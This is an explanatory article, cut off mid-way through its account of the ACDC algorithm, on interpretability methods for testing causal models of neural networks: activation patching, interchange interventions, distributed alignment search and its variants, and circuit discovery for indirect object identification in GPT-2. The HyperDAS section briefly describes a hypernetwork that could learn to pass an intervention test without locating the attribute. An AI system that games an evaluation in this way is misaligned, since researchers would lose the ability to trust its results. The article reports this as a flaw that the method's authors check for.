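# Automated hypothesis generation for causal models of neural networks: from discovered circuits to interpretable causal variables

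## What is a causal model of a neural network, and how is it tested?

A neural network computes its answers by passing numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. A training procedure sets the weights, so nobody writes down the method the network uses to add two numbers or end a sentence with the right name. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover such methods by examining the network's internals. Researchers first did this by hand. The history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers in the mid-2010s inspecting neurons one at a time and finding some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

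A causal model of a neural network is a small diagram of meaningful variables, with a rule for computing each one, proposed as a description of how the network gets its answer. It is one way to make the network understandable to people, who learn very little from a billion exact numbers. Researchers can read and overwrite every number in a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025, *Causal Abstraction*). An experiment can therefore refute a causal model, because the model predicts what the network will output when a researcher changes a value partway through the computation.

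### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then adds its output to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back to it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

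Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between tokens by taking it from the residual stream at one position and adding a result at another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, using many neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation. An activation is any value computed inside the network for a particular input, so activations change from one prompt to the next while the weights stay the same.

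A single neuron often helps represent several concepts. The residual stream also has no natural axes, since, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating it along with the weight matrices that interact with it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In a toy example from Geiger and colleagues, two inputs, each 0 or 1, feed two hidden units whose values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Neither unit corresponds to a single input, but rotating the axes back by 20 degrees recovers one input on each axis. Researchers therefore work with features, which are directions or units in the activations that respond to recognisable patterns. A feature may coincide with one neuron or span many. Researchers still disagree about which features are the right units of analysis.

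A circuit is the subset of components or features, with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. In Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, the nodes of a circuit are typically attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges mark the flow of information from one to another. To check a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. The usual measure is faithfulness:

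$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is a score for the behaviour, $N$ the full network, $C$ the circuit alone and $\emptyset$ the network with every component disabled. Suppose the score is the logit difference between two candidate answers, and it is 4 for the full network, 3 for the circuit and 0 with every component disabled. The faithfulness is then 0.75.

### Activation patching

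Activation patching, the basic experiment on a network's insides, replaces an internal activation with the value it takes on another input and measures how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations. The second run uses "The Colosseum is in", for which the expected answer is "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer. Repeating this for every attention head shows where the important ones are.

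The map depends on seemingly minor choices, such as how the landmark is altered. Some earlier work added random noise to the landmark's vector instead of swapping in another landmark, then restored components one group at a time. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was hardly visible when they swapped words. The highest values under noise were two to five times those under swapping. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that no real text produces, and they recommend swaps.

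Even when done well, this kind of patching shows only that a component matters to the answer "Paris". It doesn't show whether the component encodes the city, the country, the landmark or something with no name in English. Saying what the component encodes requires a claim that includes variables.

### Causal models and interventions

Geiger and colleagues define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of the others. Running the model means finding values that satisfy all the mechanisms at once. If the variables do not feed back into one another, each input has exactly one solution.

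An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. For example, a model might have a digit $X$ and a variable $Y$ that is true when $X$ is greater than 5. If $X = 3$, $Y$ is false. If an intervention then sets $Y$ to true, $X$ is still 3, but $Y$ no longer depends on $X$, and anything computed from $Y$ uses the new value. This distinguishes a causal model from a table of correlations, in which a true $Y$ would be evidence that $X$ is greater than 5.

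A neural network already fits the definition of a causal model, with activations as its variables and weights that supply the mechanisms. Sun and Toneva (2026) observe in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the same network also has causal models at other levels of detail, from a single variable that computes the whole function in one step to a variable for each neuron, perhaps a billion in total. The single-variable model is trivially correct but uninformative. A high-level causal model, or hypothesis, lies between these extremes and has a handful of variables that a person can interpret.

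### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network takes three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and always returns the correct sum. (The example is a variant of one from the Stanford AI Lab.) One hypothesis is that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. Another is that it first computes $T = b + c$ and then adds $a$. Both predict the correct sum for every input, so checking the network's outputs cannot distinguish them.

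An interchange intervention can test whether a network that adds three numbers first computes $S$, the sum of the first two, or $T$, the sum of the last two. It uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs each hypothesized causal model on the source, records the value of its intermediate variable, then runs the model on the base with the variable set to that value. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 8). $S$ is 9 on the source, so the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. $T$ is 13 on the source, so the base run gives 1 + 13 = 14. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, at the place suspected of carrying the intermediate result. An output of 12 supports $S$ and rules out $T$ at that place, and an output of 14 does the reverse.

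A single pair of inputs can still mislead. With the source (4, 5, 6), both hypotheses predict 12, so the experiment can't distinguish them. Working through everything the place might carry shows that even (4, 5, 8) leaves some possibilities indistinguishable.

| What the patched place carries | Answer with source (4, 5, 8) | Answer with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
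| $a$ | 9 | 7 |
| $b$ | 9 | 8 |
| $c$ | 11 | 10 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 12 | 9 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 14 | 11 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 14 | 12 |
| all three | 17 | 13 |

An answer of 14 fits both $b + c$ and $a + c$, and only the second source distinguishes them. Because the choice of inputs determines which possibilities a test can distinguish, a serious test uses many pairs.

### When a high-level model abstracts a network

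An exact comparison requires an alignment, which specifies which part of the network corresponds to which variable in the high-level causal model. Formally, an alignment has two parts. The first assigns each high-level variable $X$ a separate set of low-level variables and leaves the rest unassigned. The second maps the activations in each set to values of the corresponding $X$. Many low-level variables can be left unassigned. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) works through a small network in which an entire row of neurons corresponds to nothing in the high-level model.

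Write $L$ for the network and $H$ for the hypothesis. The alignment gives a translation $\tau$ from complete states of $L$ to complete states of $H$, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on $L$ to interventions on $H$. The hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network when, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

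On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it, and then translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run the hypothesis under it. Both sides must give the same state.

Suppose the adding network has two hidden units, $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = c$, and outputs their sum. If $S$ is aligned with $h_1$, forcing $h_1$ to 9 on the base input (1, 2, 3) gives the output 12. This translates to $S = 9$ and an answer of 12, which matches the result of forcing $S$ to 9 in the hypothesis. Aligning $T$ with $h_1$ fails before any patching. The unit holds 9 on both (4, 5, 8) and (4, 5, 0), but $T$ is 13 on the first and 5 on the second, and no map from activations to values can send 9 to both. Geiger and colleagues show that the researcher only has to specify where each variable sits in the network and how the two models' inputs correspond. Running both models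 on the same inputs then determines the map, unless it produces a conflict like this one.

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and trained networks rarely satisfy it. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a graded measure, defined as the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the hypothesis give the same output. In the toy network, $S$ aligned with $h_1$ scores 100%. If all the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, $T$ aligned with $h_1$ scores 6.7%, only because the two predictions coincide for some pairs, such as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). Aligning $T$ with $h_2$, or with both units together, raises its score to only 10%. Both hypotheses match the network's behaviour perfectly when there are no interventions.

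*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the usual interpretation of an IIA score: at 100% the high-level model exactly abstracts the network, and anything lower means an approximate abstraction, to that degree. This is slightly generous, because the equation above requires agreement on every variable and every covered intervention, whereas IIA compares only final outputs, in practice on a sample of pairs. More fundamentally, a high score can also mislead because of how freely researchers may choose the alignment.

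Geiger and colleagues also give an example in which the equation always holds. The task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. They set a small network's weights by hand to implement it, with four neurons of the first hidden layer aligned to one variable and four to the other. Three possible shapes in each of four positions give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable and 531,441 for swapping both from separate sources. They checked these in code and found that the network and algorithm agree on all of them. When the weights are learned through training, inspecting them gives no indication of whether the network implements the algorithm. Finding axes on which the algorithm does abstract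 the trained network requires distributed alignment search, a method that learns which rotation of a hidden layer best fits a given hypothesis.

Results for language models are more mixed. Mueller and colleagues tested whether models add two-digit numbers the way it is taught in school, with a variable that records whether to carry the one. The carry is 1 for the base input 17 + 25 and 0 for the source input 30 + 47, so replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. They kept only inputs that the model answered correctly. At the best layer, distributed alignment search reached an IIA of 65% on Llama-3.1 8B and 35% on Gemma-2 2B. For easy multiple-choice science questions, they tested the hypothesis that the model determines the position of the right option before retrieving its letter. The position variable reached an IIA of 84% on Llama and 88% on Gemma.

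The 65% score for the hypothesis that Llama carries the one has at least two explanations. The hypothesis may be wrong because the model adds by some other method, or it may be right but the search looked in the wrong place or for the wrong kind of feature. The second explanation is plausible because, in a competition built on the same benchmark, entries that allowed nonlinear features were substantially better at locating causal variables, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). If the hypothesis is wrong, the score alone doesn't show what method the model uses instead.

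### Two directions of work

The alignment and IIA methods described so far are top-down, meaning that researchers start with a high-level model and look for it in the network. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes existing top-down methods as hypothesis testing, where someone proposes a candidate model and the method checks whether the network implements it. In bottom-up work, researchers start with the network. They pick a behaviour, find the components or features that matter for it, and then investigate what those do. Circuit discovery algorithms now automate much of the search.

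Sun and Toneva identify a similar gap in top-down and bottom-up work. In top-down work, they write, the alignment step can be automatic and statistically rigorous, but "proposing candidate algorithms is highly ad hoc", and for complex tasks it is often unclear how to formulate a plausible one. In bottom-up work, the search for a circuit is a well-posed optimisation problem, but interpreting the circuit typically takes much manual effort. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes that effort as a loop in which researchers guess what a component does, test the guess and revise it several times until they are satisfied with the explanation.

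The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has the same split. One track scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding a causal variable. In the second track, entrants submit a location and a set of features, but the organisers wrote the causal model and provide it with the task. Entrants don't have to produce a hypothesis in either track.

Geiger and colleagues show that the claim "this circuit is sufficient for this behaviour" is itself a causal model, but one with only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether someone has cut the connections outside the circuit. None of these corresponds to a carry in addition, a running sum or the position of an answer. To get from a list of heads and edges to a model with variables like those, somebody has to decide which parts belong together, what quantity they jointly represent, what values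 it can take and what rule determines its value.

Those decisions connect the bottom-up direction to the top-down one, and researchers commonly describe them as largely manual. How far can an algorithm or another AI system make them, starting from a discovered circuit or the raw network and ending with named causal variables that survive interchange interventions? The answer may well differ for each decision.

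## Where do high-level hypotheses come from, and which part of testing them is automatic?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls top-down work "what-then-where", because researchers first propose what the network computes and then search for where it does so. Computers now do nearly all of the searching, but the hypotheses have mostly come from people, who tend to say where they got them.

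### The method a person would use

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) consider a network that adds three numbers and suggest that a person doing the same task "might follow an algorithm" of adding the first two numbers and then the third. They proposed that order because people do sums that way, not because anything in the network pointed to it, and then used interventions to test whether the network does the same.

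The hypothesis for the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike came from psychology. Developmental and cognitive psychologists have long used this task to test relational reasoning, and widely assume that people first judge each pair and then compare the two judgements. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, tested that two-variable model on a small network they had trained on the task. They also wrote two alternative models, one that stores only whether the first pair matches and one that stores only the identity of the first object. All three models solve the task perfectly.

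In the first hidden layer of a network 16 units wide, the best alignment for the two-variable model reached an IIA of 100%. The model with only the first pair reached 90%, and the model with only the first object reached 52%, about chance. So the psychologists' account of people also described this network. The 90% is weaker evidence against that account than it seems, because a network that judges both pairs necessarily judges the first one.

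### Theories from logic and linguistics

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Logicians have worked on parts of it for decades, and their theories include intermediate quantities that a researcher can turn into causal variables.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) took the hypothesis in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* from the theory of monotonicity, which describes what happens to an inference when a more general or more specific word replaces another. For example, if children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Negation reverses the direction, so if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. The hypothesis has one intermediate variable, which records which of the two words entails the other, and a rule that reverses this relation when the sentences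 contain "not". They had built their test set of 2,678 sentence pairs by hand on the same principle, and they call the hypothesis "simply an algorithmic description" of that construction. They therefore had a causal model of the task before they had a network to explain.

The network was BERT, an early transformer language model. After training on a standard inference dataset, it got 94.4% of the pairs without negation right but only 2.2% of the pairs with negation. After further training on some negated pairs, it got 90% of negated pairs with unfamiliar words right. To find out whether it now used the variable, the researchers considered three token positions in each of 12 layers, or 36 places in total. They didn't have the resources to test every place fully, so they sampled swaps at all 36, chose the most promising one and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for each combination of base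 and source.

Within four groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, every swap had the effect the hypothesis predicted. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth. This rules out chance, but the largest group covers less than 4% of the test set. The authors' explanations for this shortfall all concern the search. For instance, BERT might store the variable in different places for different inputs, or in part of a vector, whereas they swapped only whole vectors.

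The 2021 study tested a larger theory. Its dataset contains pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", and an algorithm labels each pair using natural logic, which derives inferences directly from the structure of sentences. The algorithm works up a tree, computing the relation between matching words, then matching phrases, and finally the two sentences. For each phrase in the tree, Geiger and colleagues formed a separate hypothesis that the network computes the relation for that phrase and uses it in the final answer. BERT answered 88% of the test pairs correctly and partly followed the tree. An LSTM, an older type of network, answered 46% correctly and showed no such structure.

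In both studies, the researchers took the hypothesis from the procedure that generated the data. This guarantees that the hypothesis gives the right answers, but few tasks of practical interest come with a labelling algorithm. Training also helped the 2021 networks, because it covered the relation between every pair of matching phrases and so included predicting the hypothesis's intermediate values. The LSTM had the same training but did not develop the structure, so this kind of training isn't enough to produce it.

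Some linguists would like theory to play a stronger role. In their NeurIPS 2025 workshop poster, *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose that researchers test only alignments consistent with known linguistic rules. One example is a Turkish rule that changes the sound of "n" before "g". If a language model has a feature for that rule, disabling that feature should make the model produce the unchanged "n". The poster reports no results, and the approach would help only where linguists already have a rule.

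### Four ways to check a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. They told it to say yes only if an item "costs between" two amounts, then gave it a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers had no labelling algorithm to borrow as a hypothesis, so they wrote down four causal models that would solve the task perfectly and that a person could understand. They give no further grounds for choosing these four.

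| Hypothesis | Intermediate variable | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% |
| Left and right boundary | that, and whether the price is below the upper limit | 86% |
| Mid-point distance | the mid-point between the two limits | 70% |
| Bracket identity | the pair of limits, stored as one interval | 72% |

Suppose the limits are \$3.50 and \$8.50 in both prompts, and the price is \$2.00 in the base and \$5.00 in the source. Alpaca should answer no to the base prompt. Under the left-boundary hypothesis, the swap changes "not above the lower limit" to "above the lower limit", and since \$2.00 is also below \$8.50, the answer becomes yes. Under the mid-point hypothesis, the answer stays no because the mid-point is \$6.00 in both prompts. The bracket hypothesis also predicts no change.

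Alpaca mostly behaved as the boundary hypotheses predict. The other two hypotheses scored 70% and 72%, only 10 to 12 points above the roughly 60% that a randomly chosen alignment scores for them. That baseline is about 50% for the boundary hypotheses. Random alignments score this high because a yes-or-no answer is often right by accident. The left-boundary model outscored the more complete model with both boundaries, so choosing the hypothesis with the highest IIA would have selected the one that explains less. Wu and colleagues suggest that aligning two variables at once is harder.

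They also checked whether the result depended on the exact prompts. An alignment fitted with one pair of limits worked just as well with another (95%). Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the score by only a few points. The same search on a network with random weights scored as high as 69% at some positions, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer, but its score fell to zero in every robustness check.

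This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with each limit. It is weaker evidence that no other description fits better, because Wu and colleagues tested only three alternatives. They concede that a failed search would not prove that there is no structure, partly because they are limited to "the space of causal models we think to test ourselves".

### Counting months in base 10

People also revise their hypotheses after looking at a network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The natural guess was that the model finds the answer by moving around a circle. Earlier work had found that language models arrange months and weekdays in circles in their activations, and that small transformers trained on modular addition (in which 12 is followed by 1, as on a clock) use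 periodic representations that fit a circle.

The researchers began with a causal model built on almost no assumptions, with variables for the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. If the source is "three months after January" and the base is "one month after July", swapping in the source's starting month should give February, its number should give October, and its result should give April. They used distributed alignment search to look for each variable in every layer, separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums such as 6 + 8.

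The results from all four tasks pointed to the MLP in layer 18, at the last token. Just before this MLP, the researchers could swap the starting month and the number of months independently, with an IIA of 93% and 98%. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points and it became possible to swap the result. Ordinary addition had the same pattern, though its two inputs were less separable, at 62% and 64%. The researchers could not reliably find a circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the result had begun to appear.

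They hypothesized from this resemblance between months and ordinary sums that Llama first adds 6 and 8 (August is the eighth month) to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. The revised causal model contains a variable that nobody had included at the start, the sum before conversion. It also makes the risky prediction that activations should be interchangeable between questions about months and plain arithmetic.

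The sums are largely interchangeable between arithmetic and questions about months. When the researchers patched the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February, about as often as it answers ordinary questions about months correctly. Patching from months into arithmetic produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, if one counts cases where Llama answers 114 instead of 14. These patches gave different answers for 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. Even for questions about months that Llama had answered wrongly, patching produced the correct sum 63% of the time. This fits its pattern of errors. Llama correctly answers every question that stays within the year but only 55% of those that run past December, a difference one would not expect if it found the answer by moving around a circle of months.

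The researchers then traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. A group with period 2 tracks whether the sum is odd or even, and a group with period 10 tracks its last digit.

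The evidence is weakest for weekdays. Results from patching between weekdays and arithmetic were shifted by four, as if Monday were day 5, and the researchers adjusted their predictions to match. In another experiment, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, and they say they have no good explanation for this. They also do not explain how Llama turns 14 into February.

Automatic search played a large part in this discovery, but it only scored the three variables it was given. People decided to run ordinary addition alongside the calendar tasks, noticed that the plots looked alike, and proposed the sum as the missing variable.

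### How distributed alignment search works

Once a hypothesis exists, most of the remaining work is finding where the network represents each variable. Before 2023, researchers tried candidate locations one by one, and the Stanford AI Lab described the set of possible alignments as "astronomically large". They narrowed the set with rough indicators, such as whether a simple classifier could predict the variable's value from a given vector. They also usually assumed that each variable has its own neurons.

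Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues introduced, drops that assumption and replaces trial and error with gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks. The researcher picks a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activation vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen place.
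2. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix $R$, which expresses them along new axes.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the mixed vector back, put it into the base run and let the network finish.
5. Compare the network's answer with the answer that the hypothesis gives when its own variable takes the value from the source.
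6. Adjust $R$ to bring the two answers closer together.

With $L$ for the network, $H$ for the hypothesis, $V$ for the variable and $P$ for the operation that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the objective is

$$\min_R \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{CE}\Big(L_{h \leftarrow h'}(b),\; H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\Big), \qquad h' = R^{\top}\big(P R h_s + (I - P) R h_b\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the answer the hypothesis predicts. Training changes only $R$, while the network's weights and the hypothesis stay fixed.

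The toy network whose two hidden units hold its inputs rotated by 20 degrees shows why the rotation matters. The network adds the two hidden values, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is above zero, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The hypothesis has one variable for each input, so replacing the first variable's value in the base (0, 1) with its value in the source (1, 1) should change the output to "true".

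The hidden units hold (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. Replacing the base's first value with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still outputs "false" and the hypothesis appears to fail. If the researcher first undoes the rotation, the two vectors become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28). The total is now 0.08, so the network outputs "true", as predicted. A researcher can work out the rotation by hand in this toy case, whereas DAS finds it from examples, in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

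Searching with DAS changed the results for some hypotheses. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, one hypothesis reached an IIA of 100% with DAS but only 60% when groups of neurons were tried one by one. Geiger and colleagues also returned to the negation task, testing the hypothesis that the network stores both whether there is a negation and which word entails the other. In layer 9 of a BERT model, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100% on the training data. The 2020 study had tested much the same hypothesis but found agreement only on small groups of examples.

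They then used a second rotation to split the part of the vector they had aligned with entailment between the words. It split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. BERT was storing the identities of the two words together, with no separate representation of the relation between them. The variable's name was therefore misleading, even though the hypothesis had a perfect score. The researchers discovered this because they thought to test for it. The variables for matching pairs of objects did not split in this way.

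### Learning the size and the position

DAS still leaves some choices to the researcher. One is $k$, the number of dimensions a variable occupies. For a vector with 1,024 dimensions, a thorough search would have to run DAS 1,024 times. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues developed for the Alpaca study, learns the size along with the rotation by giving each rotated coordinate $i$ a weight between 0 and 1:

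$$M_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right)\cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right)$$

The weight is close to 1 for coordinates between the boundaries $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$ and close to 0 outside them. Training moves the boundaries and gradually lowers $\beta$, which sharpens the edges until each coordinate is either fully swapped or left alone. In Alpaca, each variable the method located needed only 5% to 10% of the available dimensions. The researchers still ran the search separately at each token position in seven layers.

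*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automated the choice of token position. It trained a second network, a hypernetwork, that reads a description such as "the country of a city" along with the target model's activations on two prompts, then chooses which tokens to pair and which directions to swap. For the prompts "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", the hypernetwork pairs the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris". After the swap, the target model, Llama3-8B, continues the first prompt with "France".

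RAVEL is a benchmark that covers 23 attributes of things such as cities and Nobel laureates. It tests whether a method can change one attribute and leave the others alone. HyperDAS scored 84.7, the average of its success rates on these two tasks, against 76.0 for the best earlier method, in which a person fixes the token position. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation.

A network that chooses where to intervene can learn to pass the test without locating the attribute. If the description and the prompt reveal whether the answer should change, the network can pick an effective place when it should and an ineffective one when it shouldn't. Sun and colleagues hid part of the prompt from the hypernetwork to prevent this, but their results still leave some doubt. On cities, the best version mostly read the attribute from the last token of the source's name and wrote it to the second-last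 token of the base's name. They point out that if a place stores an attribute, reading and writing should both work there. When they required the two places to match, the score fell to 76.9, which removed nearly all of the improvement.

| Method | What people supply | What the method learns |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping whole vectors | hypothesis, inputs, list of places to try | nothing, as the computer tries each place |
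| DAS | hypothesis, inputs, layer, token position, number of dimensions | rotation |
| Boundless DAS | hypothesis, inputs, layer, token position | rotation, number of dimensions |
| HyperDAS | description of the concept, inputs with expected answers, layer, number of dimensions | token positions, directions to swap |

A program can loop over every layer and position, so choosing the places in the middle column takes computing time but little thought. Forming the hypothesis still takes human thought. In a short talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) says that gradient descent can "automatically" look for where a network stores a variable, but the talk starts from "our intuitive algorithmic hypotheses". HyperDAS comes closest to doing without a written causal model, since it accepts a phrase in English. Someone still has to choose the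 phrase, though, and the benchmark's designers had already listed the attributes and worked out the correct answer after each swap.

None of these methods can propose a variable, because they need a hypothesis to supply the expected answers. DAS learns by comparing the network's output after a swap with the output the hypothesis predicts for the same swap. Computing that prediction requires the variable's value on the source input and the rule that turns this value into an answer. Without the rule, DAS has no expected answers to train on.

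### Tasks that nobody knows how to do

People can explain how they add numbers, check prices and count months. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* makes the same point about two-digit addition, for which researchers can propose a method "because we master this task". Their first proposal may still be wrong, as it was for the months. The hypothesis that Llama carries the one may be another case. It reached only 65% in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. That test used the same model, Llama-3.1 8B, and neurons that track a sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on do not obviously need a carry. The connection is a guess, but it illustrates how the method people learn in school can be a poor guide to the network's.

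Protein folding is the standard example of a task where people have no method to start from. A network trained on it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists can check the prediction against a measured structure, but they have no step-by-step procedure for getting from the sequence to the shape, and so no list of intermediate quantities to look for. They could test individual ideas, such as whether the network represents a particular local shape. That would show that one quantity matters, but it wouldn't show which others the network computes or how it combines them.

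Trying many candidate models would not solve this, because someone or something still has to generate them. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* describes enumerating candidates as resource-intensive in general and impossible for systems that people don't fully understand, so it tries to learn the high-level model from the network itself. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, instead identify what a rough hypothesis is missing by examining the inputs on which it fails. Bottom-up methods can start with only a behaviour to explain and a way to measure it, without a hypothesis about the intermediate steps.

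## How do algorithms find the components that produce a behaviour?

Circuit discovery algorithms automate a procedure that researchers first carried out by hand. In the best-known example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences that mention two people. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI).

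### Tracing a circuit by hand

To measure the behaviour, Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They also wrote contrast prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These keep the grammar but repeat no name, so they have no single right answer.

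The researchers then worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes directly to another. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a contrast prompt, and only a few heads had much effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from 0) sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these last two heads normally shift the output away from the right answer.

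The first three heads attend mostly to "Mary", so the researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they passed names through each head's weights and checked whether the same name came out among the top five predictions. It did more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so they called these heads "name movers". They then looked for the heads that influence where the name movers attend, and for the heads that influence those heads.

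The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before. Others, called S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John), carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues kept the circuit's 26 heads and replaced each remaining head's output with its average over the contrast prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's score. The 26 heads are not a self-contained mechanism, though, because the test left all the MLP layers running, and the model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

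A circuit can also be faithful while leaving out backup heads. When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes, revealed little difference between the two. However, a deliberate search for bad cases found sets whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between their logit differences, nearly the whole of the original logit difference. A third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to be needed. Removing any one of them changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in at least one test.

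### ACDC

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that several manual studies had followed the same workflow. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts, a metric and how finely to divide the network, for instance into heads and MLP layers. Then they patch repeatedly until they have removed as much of the network as they can. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

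ACDC treats the network as a graph whose edges run from each component to every later component that can read its output. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 such edges. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the model on the contrast prompts and store every activation.
2. Start at the output and consider the edges leading into it, one at a time.
3. Replace what passes along one edge with its stored value from the contrast prompt, and run the model on the original prompt.
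4. If the model's predictions barely change, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Move back to the next component and repeat until every component has had its turn.

With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for the graph that remains so far and $\tau$ for the threshold, ACDC deletes the edge from $w$ to $v$ when

$$D_{KL}\big(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}\big) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

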